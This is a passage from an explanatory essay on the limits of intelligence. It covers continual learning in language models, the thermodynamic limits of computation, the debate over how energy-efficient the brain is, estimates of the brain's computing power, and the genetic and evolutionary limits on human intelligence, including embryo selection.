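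All these results come from the developers of new methods, and the usual tests may be too easy. In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues tested existing methods under more realistic conditions, in which the model had to write out its answers unaided. The success rate was 38.5%, while earlier work had reported more than 96%. An edited model may also repeat a new fact without using it elsewhere. For example, it might correctly name a company's new director but give the old director's birthplace when asked where the director was born.

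### Learning after training

Companies usually freeze a model's parameters before they release it. The model can use the information in its context window, but loses it when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. A new employee, by contrast, gradually learns how an office works and what the boss dislikes.

Continual learning aims to let models keep improving without losing old abilities. The forgetting in the two-parameter example also happens in large models. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which training on one new task after another damaged knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models of one to seven billion parameters, the damage grew with size. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026), a preprint on models from the middle of that year, also describes such forgetting as common.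 Some of the loss is only apparent, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer responds to the task correctly.

Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces forgetting. In the small model, training on both examples gives *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. Hou and colleagues describe a ten-billion-parameter model that learned from new text while forgetting almost nothing, because its training included a small share of the old text. Brains may use a similar method. The hippocampus replays recent experiences during sleep, and many neuroscientists think this lets the cortex absorb them gradually without overwriting older memories.

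Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, also tends to cause less forgetting than training it to imitate examples. The model learns from answers it produced itself, so its behaviour usually stays close to what it was, while imitation can change it much more. But rewards are easiest to give when a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for much everyday work.

Many products leave the model's parameters unchanged and instead save notes in an external memory to retrieve later. Notes are easy to write and correct, but they go out of date, and irrelevant ones accumulate. A summary can also leave out the reason for a decision, and without it the model may undo an improvement in a later session.

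Researchers disagree about how much the lack of continual learning matters. Some regard it as the main obstacle to AI that can do any human job. Others think that longer contexts, better retrieval and more computation will make a system behave as if it had learned. Hou and colleagues take a middle position, that notes and tools already provide some of the benefit of learning, but people still do much of the work of improving them. The practical evidence doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reported that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee when tested on the organization's real tasks. An inability to learn on the job could explain some of that failure, but so could ordinary mistakes.

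If developers solve the problem, copying will make the solution much more valuable. Hou and colleagues cite the argument that a model could combine what its copies learn in different workplaces, and so in effect learn every job. This would resemble Bostrom's hourly exchange of memories.

### Learning from less text

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. By age 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, according to Xie and Alanwar. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 28,000 to 375,000 times as many.

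The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Children also see, touch and experiment, and they start with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. A large model learns dozens of languages and far more facts than any person knows. Learning grammar alone seems to take much less text. In the 2023 BabyLM competition, researchers trained models on 100 million words or fewer, and the best scored higher on the competition's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words.

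A large model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its context window, sometimes as quickly as a person. But this ability comes from training on an enormous amount of text, and the new skill is lost when the context is cleared. The amount of text matters less to a company running thousands of copies than it would to a child, because the company pays for the training only once.

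## Energy and the physical limits of computation

A company pays to train a model once but pays for electricity whenever a copy runs. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. How far a computer could improve on the brain's efficiency depends partly on the least energy physics allows for a computation.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must produce heat. Imagine a box that holds one gas molecule and stores one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. To erase the bit, a machine has to leave the molecule on the left wherever it started. It can do this by pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so the push takes work, which ends up as heat. The least possible amount is

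*kT* ln 2

where *kT* is the energy of random thermal motion, as in the case of ion channels. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists often give such small energies in electronvolts (eV), and the Landauer limit is just under 0.02 eV.

At the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Spikes arrive at the brain's synapses roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ times a second in total, so the brain uses as much energy per arrival as 7 million to 70 million erasures would require.

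The gap between the brain's energy use and Landauer's limit can't all be counted as waste. Besides erasing bits, a synapse weights the incoming signal by its own strength, passes on the result and sometimes changes its strength, and nobody knows the minimum number of erasures this requires. Some of the brain's 20 watts also keeps cells alive. And the limit can be reached only by a process that runs very slowly, so a fast one always loses more energy.

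Some physicists doubt that the brain comes anywhere near the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. He adds that some biological processes, such as building proteins, are much more efficient. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) gives chemical gradients as another example of inefficiency, since billions of molecules communicate only about 5 bits.

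### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses roughly half a million times as much energy to compute as thermodynamics requires. He based this on the thousands of ions that a neuron must move back across every part of its membrane before it can fire again. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell, a programmer who works on graphics chips and machine learning, quotes the passage and rounds the figure up to a factor of a million. He thinks the estimate is badly wrong for any kind of computer people know how to build.

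Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) starts its calculations with reliability. A switch holds its bit behind an energy barrier, and thermal motion sometimes knocks the bit over the barrier. The chance of this is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*) for a barrier of energy *E*. With a barrier of 0.02 eV, close to the Landauer limit, the switch is wrong about half the time. At 0.1 eV it is wrong about 2% of the time, and at 1 eV about once in 10¹⁷. An ordinary computer loses the barrier energy as heat when it switches, so Cannell takes 1 eV, about 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy needed in practice for a reliable bit.

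Sending bits along wires also takes energy. Cannell treats a wire as a row of segments a nanometre long and assumes that each loses up to 1 eV to pass a bit along. This gives roughly 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit for each millimetre, which is about what the wires in real chips lose. The brain has around a million kilometres of axons and dendrites. If they carry 10 bits a second on average, signalling needs about 1 watt.

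Synapses also need energy, because they represent quantities and not just ones and zeros. A synapse does this by the number of particles it moves, such as ions crossing a membrane. If the average number is *N*, random variation is about √*N*, so the synapse can distinguish only about √*N* levels. Eight-bit precision requires 256 levels and therefore about 65,000 particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, each synaptic event takes 10,000 eV. That comes to 0.16 watts for 10¹⁴ events a second and 1.6 watts for 10¹⁵.

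Wires and synapses together therefore need between 1 and 3 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a brain of its size.

A smaller brain would have shorter wires, but one argument is that it would overheat. If it were ten times smaller in every direction, the same 10 watts would have to leave through a hundredth of the surface area. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because blood does most of the cooling. About three-quarters of a litre flows through the brain each minute, and it can carry away 20 watts while warming by less than half a degree. However, a much smaller brain would have less room for blood vessels.

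The estimate for synapses depends heavily on the assumption of eight-bit precision. Synapses measured in rat hippocampus had about 26 distinguishable strengths, which by the same rule would require only 26², or about 700, particles. The minimum power for 10¹⁴ events would then fall to about a thousandth of a watt. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than eight bits, but says the most precise ones account for most of the energy.

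### The 2023 rebuttals

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A machine can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place and lose only *kT* ln 2, even if the bit is very reliable. It can also multiply digitally instead of using large numbers of particles. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers this way means erasing at most 16 bits, which dissipates 0.32 eV at the Landauer limit, compared with thousands of eV in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

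Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase. Brains and today's chips both work this way. He agreed that he had sometimes left out the qualifier and should have said "limits for conventional computation". He also said that a digital multiplier made of ordinary switches would save no energy, because it needs tens of thousands of them and each loses about 1 eV.

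In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he then worked backward from Yudkowsky's number. A brain running on 10 watts with 10¹⁴ events a second uses about 600,000 eV per event. Making it a million times more efficient would leave 0.6 eV per event, which is less than he estimates one reliable bit requires. By DaemonicSigil's figures, though, 0.6 eV is enough for an eight-bit multiplication. He and DaemonicSigil disagree mainly about whether a practical machine can recover the energy of its bits.

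The physicist Steven Byrnes argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that chips use a much higher voltage in their wires than necessary. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably at room temperature, but a signal of only 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise in a wire. Chips use 500 millivolts for both because that is simpler. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about (500/0.7)², or half a million, times more energy than necessary.

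Cannell's strongest evidence was that his formula matched the losses in real chips. Byrnes also matched them without assuming any physical minimum, so the match doesn't favour Cannell's theory. Each time a wire charges, it takes *CV*² of energy from the supply, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and *V* is the voltage. Byrnes estimates that a millimetre of chip wire has a capacitance of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ farads. Charging it to half a volt once every two bits takes about 11 femtojoules per bit, close to Cannell's figure of 10 for his most efficient wires.

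*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a counterexample to Cannell's minimum from a contributor called spxtr. If 1 watt of signal enters a certain 100-metre coaxial cable, 0.094 watts comes out and the rest becomes heat. With only thermal noise in the cable, the signal that arrives could carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's figure. A coaxial cable is far too thick for a chip, and reading such a signal would take an extraordinarily good receiver, but a minimum set by physics would apply to the cable as well.

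Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, organised the contest to get the argument checked. He gave prizes to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil for raising new technical points, not for being right. By the end he was "much more skeptical" and thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid.

Since Cannell's concession, neither side claims that thermodynamics alone puts the brain near its limit. The coaxial cable is very strong evidence against a minimum loss per millimetre of wire. Cannell did better on practical engineering. Byrnes describes several ways to run wires at low voltage, such as putting a tiny voltage converter beside each transistor, but he doesn't expect chipmakers to adopt them soon.

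Whether synapses operate near a physical limit remains in dispute. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), a critic asked how they could, when each spike moves 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions. Cannell replied that the particles make the signal precise. By the square-root rule, 10,000 molecules can distinguish about 100 levels, or nearly 7 bits. But a digital code can represent 7 bits with seven switches, so the synapse needs that many molecules because its signal is analogue. Whether a digital synapse would use less energy overall depends on how much else the synapse does, and nobody has a good figure for that.

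### Estimates of the brain's computing power

The most careful attempt to express the brain's work in FLOP/s is a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough.

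His *mechanistic method* adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The *functional method* starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the work of the retina. He multiplied this by roughly 10,000 to allow for the rest of the brain and got 10¹³ calculations a second. Carlsmith made similar estimates from the retina and the visual cortex.

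The *limit method* uses Landauer's result to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. If the brain has enough energy for fewer than 10²² bit erasures a second, and a computer needs no more than one FLOP to replace each, then 10²² FLOP/s should be enough. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that this was a reasonable upper bound, but that the true figure was almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower. Carlsmith's *communication method*, which compares how much information brains and computers move internally, was the least developed of his methods.

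Carlsmith thought it unlikely (less than 10%) that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Cannell considers Carlsmith's range too wide. He counts one to ten simple operations for each spike that arrives at a synapse, which keeps his total near the middle of that range.

All these figures describe the computation needed to imitate the brain, which can be quite different from the computation the brain needs to do. A commenter in the prize discussion compared this with simulating a container of gas, which might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s even though the gas itself isn't calculating anything. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) objects to using such estimates to predict when AI will arrive. Computers and brains use energy so differently that nobody would expect human-level AI to appear as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, and Yudkowsky argues that they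 use computation just as differently. His objection is a good reason not to predict dates from the estimates, but they are still useful for roughly comparing hardware.

### Chips and brains per joule

Nvidia's B200, one of the main AI chips in use in 2026, draws about 1,000 watts. Its speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number.

| | FLOP/s | Watts | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10¹³ | 20 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
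| Brain, middle estimate | 10¹⁵ | 20 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 20 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| B200, 16-bit numbers | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| B200, 4-bit numbers | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 9 × 10¹² |

By the middle estimate, the chip is faster than the brain, but the brain is about 22 times as efficient as the chip using 16-bit numbers and about 6 times as efficient as the chip using 4-bit numbers. By the low estimate, the chip is already both faster and more efficient. The chip's figures are based on peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and exclude the power used by cooling and the rest of the server.

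A 16-bit FLOP on the B200 uses about 150 million times as much energy as the Landauer limit. The chip is therefore no closer to the limit than the brain is, and physics allows computation that is much more energy-efficient than either.

The brain's clearest lead is in memory. At 5 bits for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it can hold about 60 terabytes. A B200 GPU has 192 gigabytes, so matching the brain would take more than 300 of them, drawing over 300 kilowatts. Moving the data also takes energy. Cannell imagines a network with 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths stored 3 centimetres from the processors. Reading them all once would take about 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores connection strengths in its synapses, so it has to send only spikes over such distances.

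For some work, machines may already use less energy than people. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. On B200s running at a tenth of their peak speed, each token takes about 0.9 joules, or 1.2 joules per word. A person speaking 2.5 words a second uses 8 joules of brain energy per word. But if the model writes ten words of reasoning for every word of its answer, it uses more energy than the speaker's brain.

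### Reversible computing

A computer could in principle get below the Landauer limit by not erasing information. Ordinary circuits erase it all the time. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Because the gate loses this information, it has to give off heat.

A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two.

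A long calculation done this way fills the memory with intermediate results. In 1973, Charles Bennett, also of IBM, found a way to clear them. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer to a blank part of the memory, then runs the calculation backwards. This returns every other bit to its starting value, so only the answer is left to erase.

The circuits also have to run slowly. If a wire has resistance *R* and capacitance *C*, charging it steadily to a voltage *V* over a time *t* loses about

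*CV*² × *RC*/*t*

A reversible computer that takes twice as long over each operation loses half as much energy per operation. It could make up for its slowness by having more parts, so it would suit parallel work much better than serial work.

Cannell adds that reversible circuits are larger, hard to synchronise and sensitive to noise. An ordinary chip removes small errors at every step, because setting a bit to a definite 0 or 1 wipes out the noise along with the old value. A reversible chip has to let errors build up or spend energy to erase them. In 2023, Cannell described the field as little more than the engineer Michael Frank and some graduate students. Frank has since joined Vaire Computing, a start-up that hopes to sell reversible chips.

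Cooling a computer lowers its Landauer limit, but on Earth the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the saving. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, the limit is 75 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use 74 joules to move each joule of heat from the cold chip to a warm room. A machine in deep space could do better by radiating its heat directly into its cold surroundings.

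### Using more power

A machine doesn't have to be efficient to outperform a brain. One of Cannell's readers pointed out that birds may use less energy per mile than jets, but jets are faster and carry hundreds of passengers. A brain can't use much more than 20 watts, because the body has to feed and cool it. A megawatt, a small fraction of what a large data centre draws, could run about 600 B200s and the rest of their servers. Their combined peak speed at 16 bits would be over 1,000 times the middle estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

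The electricity is also cheap compared with human labor. Byrnes considered a machine that matched a person's abilities but used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, well below the minimum wage where he lives. He expects a shortage of chips long before a shortage of electricity to run them.

Cannell agrees that chips are the tighter limit for now, but says that energy would eventually restrict the number of such machines. If each used 20 kilowatts, an entire world supply of 5 million megawatts could run only 250 million of them. He also thinks that efficiency constrains how suddenly AI could improve. If its chips were already near their practical limit, an AI that redesigned itself couldn't get a millionfold gain from them and would have to wait for factories to make more. Cannell still accepts that AI can far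 surpass people.

Efficiency matters more for a robot that has to carry its own power. A one-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 20-watt brain for 50 hours, but a single B200 for only one hour.

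## Whether evolution has reached the limit of human intelligence

A brain can use its 20 watts efficiently without being the most intelligent brain neurons could form. Some researchers think human brains are close to the best that neurons allow. Others think human intelligence is an early result that evolution has had no time to improve.

### Near the limit, or barely past the start

Hofman argues in *Evolution of the human brain* that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". But his own model puts the peak at two to three times the present brain size, so "nearly" is an exaggeration even if the model is right.

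Laughlin is more cautious. He told Scientific American that he doubts the brain has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects each addition of neurons, connections or spikes to bring less benefit than the last.

The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but Gerhard Roth, a neuroscientist at the University of Bremen, finds the same basic arrangement in their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. An arrangement that evolved separately in several lineages may be hard to improve. However, this one supports both a bee's intelligence and a person's, so brains that share it can still differ enormously in intelligence.

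Bostrom takes the opposite view. In his 2014 book, as quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that humans filled this niche because they got there first, not because they were well adapted to it. If intelligence rose gradually, the first species able to build a civilisation would be barely able to do so. Civilisation then developed much faster than genes could change.

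The argument assumes that civilisation began when people became intelligent enough, and the dates fit this poorly. People with modern-sized brains lived for well over 100,000 years without farming. Then, within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, groups that had no contact with each other began farming in the Middle East, China, Mexico and elsewhere. These groups are unlikely to have all crossed a threshold of intelligence at about the same time. A warmer, steadier climate is a more natural explanation. Civilisation also needed inventions that accumulated slowly. *How minimal is our intelligence?* describes grain storage developing from crude stone pits in 9500 BCE to buildings that could keep 80 tons of wheat for four years by 6000 BCE. People may therefore have been intelligent enough for civilisation long before it began.

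Yudkowsky gives a different argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its usual work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should keep the saved energy. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by his figure, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky adds that this growth seems to have stopped, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people. The reproductive benefits of extra thinking may have levelled off, as Laughlin would expect, but greater intelligence could still have been possible.

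He also takes the difficulty people have with some subjects as a sign that intelligence can exceed the human level. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, they could carry out every step of a mathematician's thinking by hand, but they still wouldn't understand the subject. He suggests that humans may be only one percent past the threshold of what a mind can think about.

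Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues on different grounds for a ceiling on intelligence. It draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who ranked human language with sexual reproduction and multicellular life among the great transitions in evolution. On this view, human intelligence came from a single jump and isn't on the same scale as that of other primates. But one past jump doesn't rule out another, and people differ considerably in intelligence even though nearly all have language.

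### What natural selection can do

Natural selection changes a species in small steps, and each step usually has to help, or at least do little harm, so it can't start again from a better plan. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert told Scientific American that evolving a better brain from existing parts is like building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. In the human eye, for example, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres leave from the back of the retina. Turning the human retina around would take many changes at once, and most of the stages in between would make vision worse.

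Biologists say a trait is at a local optimum when every small change to it makes things worse, even though a large one might help. Bostrom and Sandberg give the appendix as an example. Losing it entirely would have prevented a dangerous infection, but a smaller appendix gets infected more often, so natural selection may have kept it from gradually shrinking away.

If two mutations are harmful separately but useful together, a child is very unlikely to acquire both at once. A particular mutation appears in roughly one newborn in 100 million, so both would appear together about once in 10¹⁶ births, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever been born. A population sometimes acquires the two mutations one at a time, because a mildly harmful mutation can spread by luck in a small population and still be present when the second one appears.

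Even a helpful mutation spreads slowly. If each copy raises reproductive success by a fraction *s*, the number of generations it takes to go from a share *p*₀ of the population's gene copies to a share *p*₁ is about

(1/*s*) × ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))]

Bostrom and Sandberg calculate how long a mutation would take to rise in frequency from 0.01% to 50%. The number of generations is about 9.2 divided by the mutation's advantage, so an advantage of 0.1% needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, and an advantage of 10% needs 92 generations. They call the mutation recessive, but a recessive mutation, which helps only people with two copies, would take about a thousand times as long. To spread this far since farming began, roughly 400 generations ago, a mutation would have needed an advantage of about 2.3%, which is large for natural selection.

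Selection also favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, whether or not they raise intelligence. John von Neumann, whose colleagues considered him the quickest thinker of their time, had one child. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues published a study of about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with more of the genetic variants linked to longer schooling had fewer children, so these variants became slightly rarer over that period.

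### Trade-offs between abilities

In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why people aren't smarter already if simple chemical changes can improve memory. They answered that more of a mental ability isn't always better, and gave two reasons.

One is that a single task can require a balance. Someone looking for a solution has to decide how long to pursue one idea before trying another. In their example, *t* seconds on an idea yield a payoff of 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), and switching takes 5 seconds, so the payoff per second is

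(1 − e^(−0.6*t*)) / (*t* + 5)

This rate is highest when a person gives up after about 2.9 seconds. Giving up after one second reduces it by 28%, and persisting for ten reduces it by 36%. A drug that lengthens concentration would therefore help someone who gives up too early and harm someone who already persists long enough. Some experiments fit this pattern. In one, amphetamine raised the scores of people who were poor at finding a word that linked three others, but lowered the scores of people who were good at it.

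The other reason is that improving one ability can damage something else. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues gave mice extra copies of part of a receptor involved in learning, and the mice learned and remembered better. Researchers later found that similar mice were more sensitive to lasting pain. Hills and Hertwig cite Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian with an almost limitless memory, who had trouble recognising faces because he remembered every change of expression.

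If selection has already found the best balance, moving away from it must do more harm than good. For example, if two abilities share one unit of a resource and the value of each is the square root of its share, an equal split gives the highest total value. Moving to a 70–30 split raises the value of one ability by 0.13 and lowers the value of the other by 0.16.

This reasoning explains why we should be suspicious of an easy improvement, but not why intelligence would stop at its present level. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, which is the opposite of what a simple trade-off between abilities would produce. If general intelligence has a drawback, it probably affects something the tests don't measure, such as energy use or health. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs of evolved brains don't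 limit artificial minds. That is plausible for energy and health, but any mind with limited time, including an artificial one, has to decide when to drop an idea.

### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

Bostrom and Sandberg base their test for proposed enhancements, the evolutionary optimality challenge, on the same question Hills and Hertwig ask. An enhancement passes only if one of three answers explains why people don't already have it: changed conditions, a conflict between human values and reproduction, or a limit on what evolution could produce. Without such an explanation, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

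The explanation has to be specific. Suppose someone proposes a drug that improves mathematical ability, arguing that people value this ability but natural selection didn't favor it. The drug should then have some effect that would have reduced the number of offspring our ancestors had. If nobody can identify this effect, it might be a serious illness. The proposal passes if the effect turns out to be one that people would accept.

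Bostrom and Sandberg apply the test to a brain that needs more food. A treatment might increase brain growth before birth or extend the period of growth in infancy. Natural selection worked against both because food was often scarce, the brain already takes most of a newborn's energy, a larger head made birth more dangerous, and a child who matured slowly was more likely to die before adulthood. Cheap food and caesareans have weakened all these constraints, so the treatment passes the test.

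A brain 10% larger would use about 15,000 extra kilocalories a year, roughly a week's food for an adult. A forager could have died in a bad year for lack of that food, but today it costs very little in a supermarket.

The benefit of a larger brain might also be small. Large studies find a correlation of about 0.2 between brain size and intelligence test scores, and one standard deviation in brain size is about a tenth of the brain's volume. If size alone caused the whole correlation, a brain a tenth larger would add about 3 IQ points (0.2 × 15). In *Whence Better Brains?*, the economist Robin Hanson guesses that more intelligent people mostly have brains that use energy more intensively, and that this became a large advantage only when energy became easy to get. If he is right, extra energy would be more valuable than extra volume.

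Passing the test removes only one reason to expect failure. The same argument seems to support drugs that let people sleep less, since sleep saves energy and food is now plentiful. But sleep has other functions, so Bostrom and Sandberg are more hesitant to pass these drugs. A larger brain could similarly have drawbacks unrelated to food. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that the common feeling that it is wrong to improve on nature comes partly from practical worries of this kind.

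### How much room the genes leave

Genetics is a more direct way to look for a limit. Intelligence test scores differ partly because people carry different genetic variants. Thousands of these variants affect scores, nearly all of them only slightly. The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that combining the favourable variants in one person could produce someone as far beyond von Neumann in intelligence as he was beyond an ordinary person.

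Hsu's simplest model has 10,000 variants, each with a common version and a rare one that slightly lowers intelligence. If the rare version has a frequency of 10%, an average person carries 1,000 of them. Chance makes this number vary with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30

Someone three standard deviations above average therefore carries about 910, and someone six above about 820. Nobody has ever come near zero, because the chance of inheriting so few is extremely small.

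Hsu estimates that human intelligence could rise by about 100 standard deviations, the square root of 10,000. This calculation leaves out the frequency of the genetic variants, and including it gives 1,000 / 30, or about 33. Either figure is far outside the human range. IQ can't express such a difference, because the scale only ranks people against each other.

Hsu's estimate of 10,000 variants was uncertain when he made it. He compared the genes of several thousand people and found about 40 extra differences for each standard deviation in test scores, which was less than the noise in his method, between 50 and 100. Later estimates from far larger samples have also been around 10,000.

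The model also assumes that the effects of genetic variants add up. Hsu gives several reasons to believe this. Relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so selection works mainly on variants that help on their own. Two rare variants also seldom occur in the same person, so any interaction between them contributes little to the differences among people. Breeders rely on the same assumption and have produced large changes. More than 100 generations of selection in maize produced strains whose oil content differs by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day.

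These reasons are strong for differences among living people but much weaker for the extremes. In Hsu's model, nearly everyone carries between 900 and 1,100 of the harmful versions, so we can't tell from the data what happens at 500 or zero. The 32 standard deviations in maize are the gap between the highest and lowest strains, so neither strain moved that far from the starting point. Selective breeding also has harmful side effects. Modern hens, for example, use so much calcium for eggshells that many break bones. A brain with every favourable variant might run into the limits on wiring, energy or noise long before it gained the full sum of the effects.

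Side effects depend on why the unfavourable gene versions still exist. Some are probably recent mutations that do only harm and that selection hasn't yet removed. Others may persist because they help in another way. One version of the APOE gene, for example, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but may protect children against diarrhoea. For intelligence, the known side effects are mixed and often favourable. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues studied about 270,000 people and found that variants linked to higher intelligence scores were also linked to a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, but a higher risk of autism. This is evidence against a general rule that more intelligence worsens health, at least within the ordinary range.

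Some of the apparent effects of a person's genes come from their upbringing, because parents who pass on variants linked to education also tend to provide more books and better schools. Comparing siblings removes most of this influence, because chance decides which variants each child inherits. When Laurence Howe and colleagues compared about 178,000 siblings in 2022, the estimated genetic effects on years of education fell by nearly half, and those on cognitive ability by about a fifth. Most of the estimated effect on intelligence remains, but predictions that ignore this problem are too optimistic.

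### Embryo selection

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could have each embryo's DNA tested and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Embryos from the same parents vary in their genetic scores only about 1/√2 times as much as unrelated people do. If the score has a correlation *r* with IQ, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

*E* × 15 × *r*/√2

where *E* is how many standard deviations the best of the embryos should be above their average. For ten embryos, *E* is 1.54.

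| Share of IQ variation the score explains (*r*²) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Savage's team could explain about 5% of the variation. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the predictors available then. In 2024, The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering customers more than six points from the best of ten embryos. For that gain, a score would have to explain about 14% of the variation among siblings. The table also assumes that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, which it often doesn't, and many couples have fewer than five embryos to choose from.

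Larger gains would need many rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, laboratories would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them and select again, so each generation would take months instead of decades. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reports his view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He also considers replacing the harmful mutations in an embryo's genome, which he compares to spell-checking. In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of embryo selection could add up to 130 IQ points if the effects keep adding up. Researchers have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but the human versions are still experimental, and a child born after ten untested rounds could have serious defects that genetic scores had not predicted.

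### Recent selection in ancient DNA

DNA from old skeletons lets researchers check whether the frequency of these variants had stopped changing. In 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues released a study of 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years and 6,510 living people. They looked for variants whose frequency moved steadily in one direction, which migration and chance seldom cause. Variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores, higher income and longer schooling became more common, while those associated with schizophrenia became rarer.

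Such a change can happen much faster than the spread of one new mutation. In Hsu's model, lowering the frequency of each harmful version from 10% to 9.7% gives the average person 30 fewer of them and raises average intelligence by one standard deviation.

Nobody knows whether selection favoured intelligence itself. Researchers identify the variants by testing people in modern industrial societies, and the same variants may have affected health, fertility or behaviour in ways that mattered more to early farmers. The study also covers only one part of the world. But if its findings hold, the genes behind human intelligence were still changing within the past 14,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution had reached a fixed biological limit.

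## Whether better hardware brings greater intelligence

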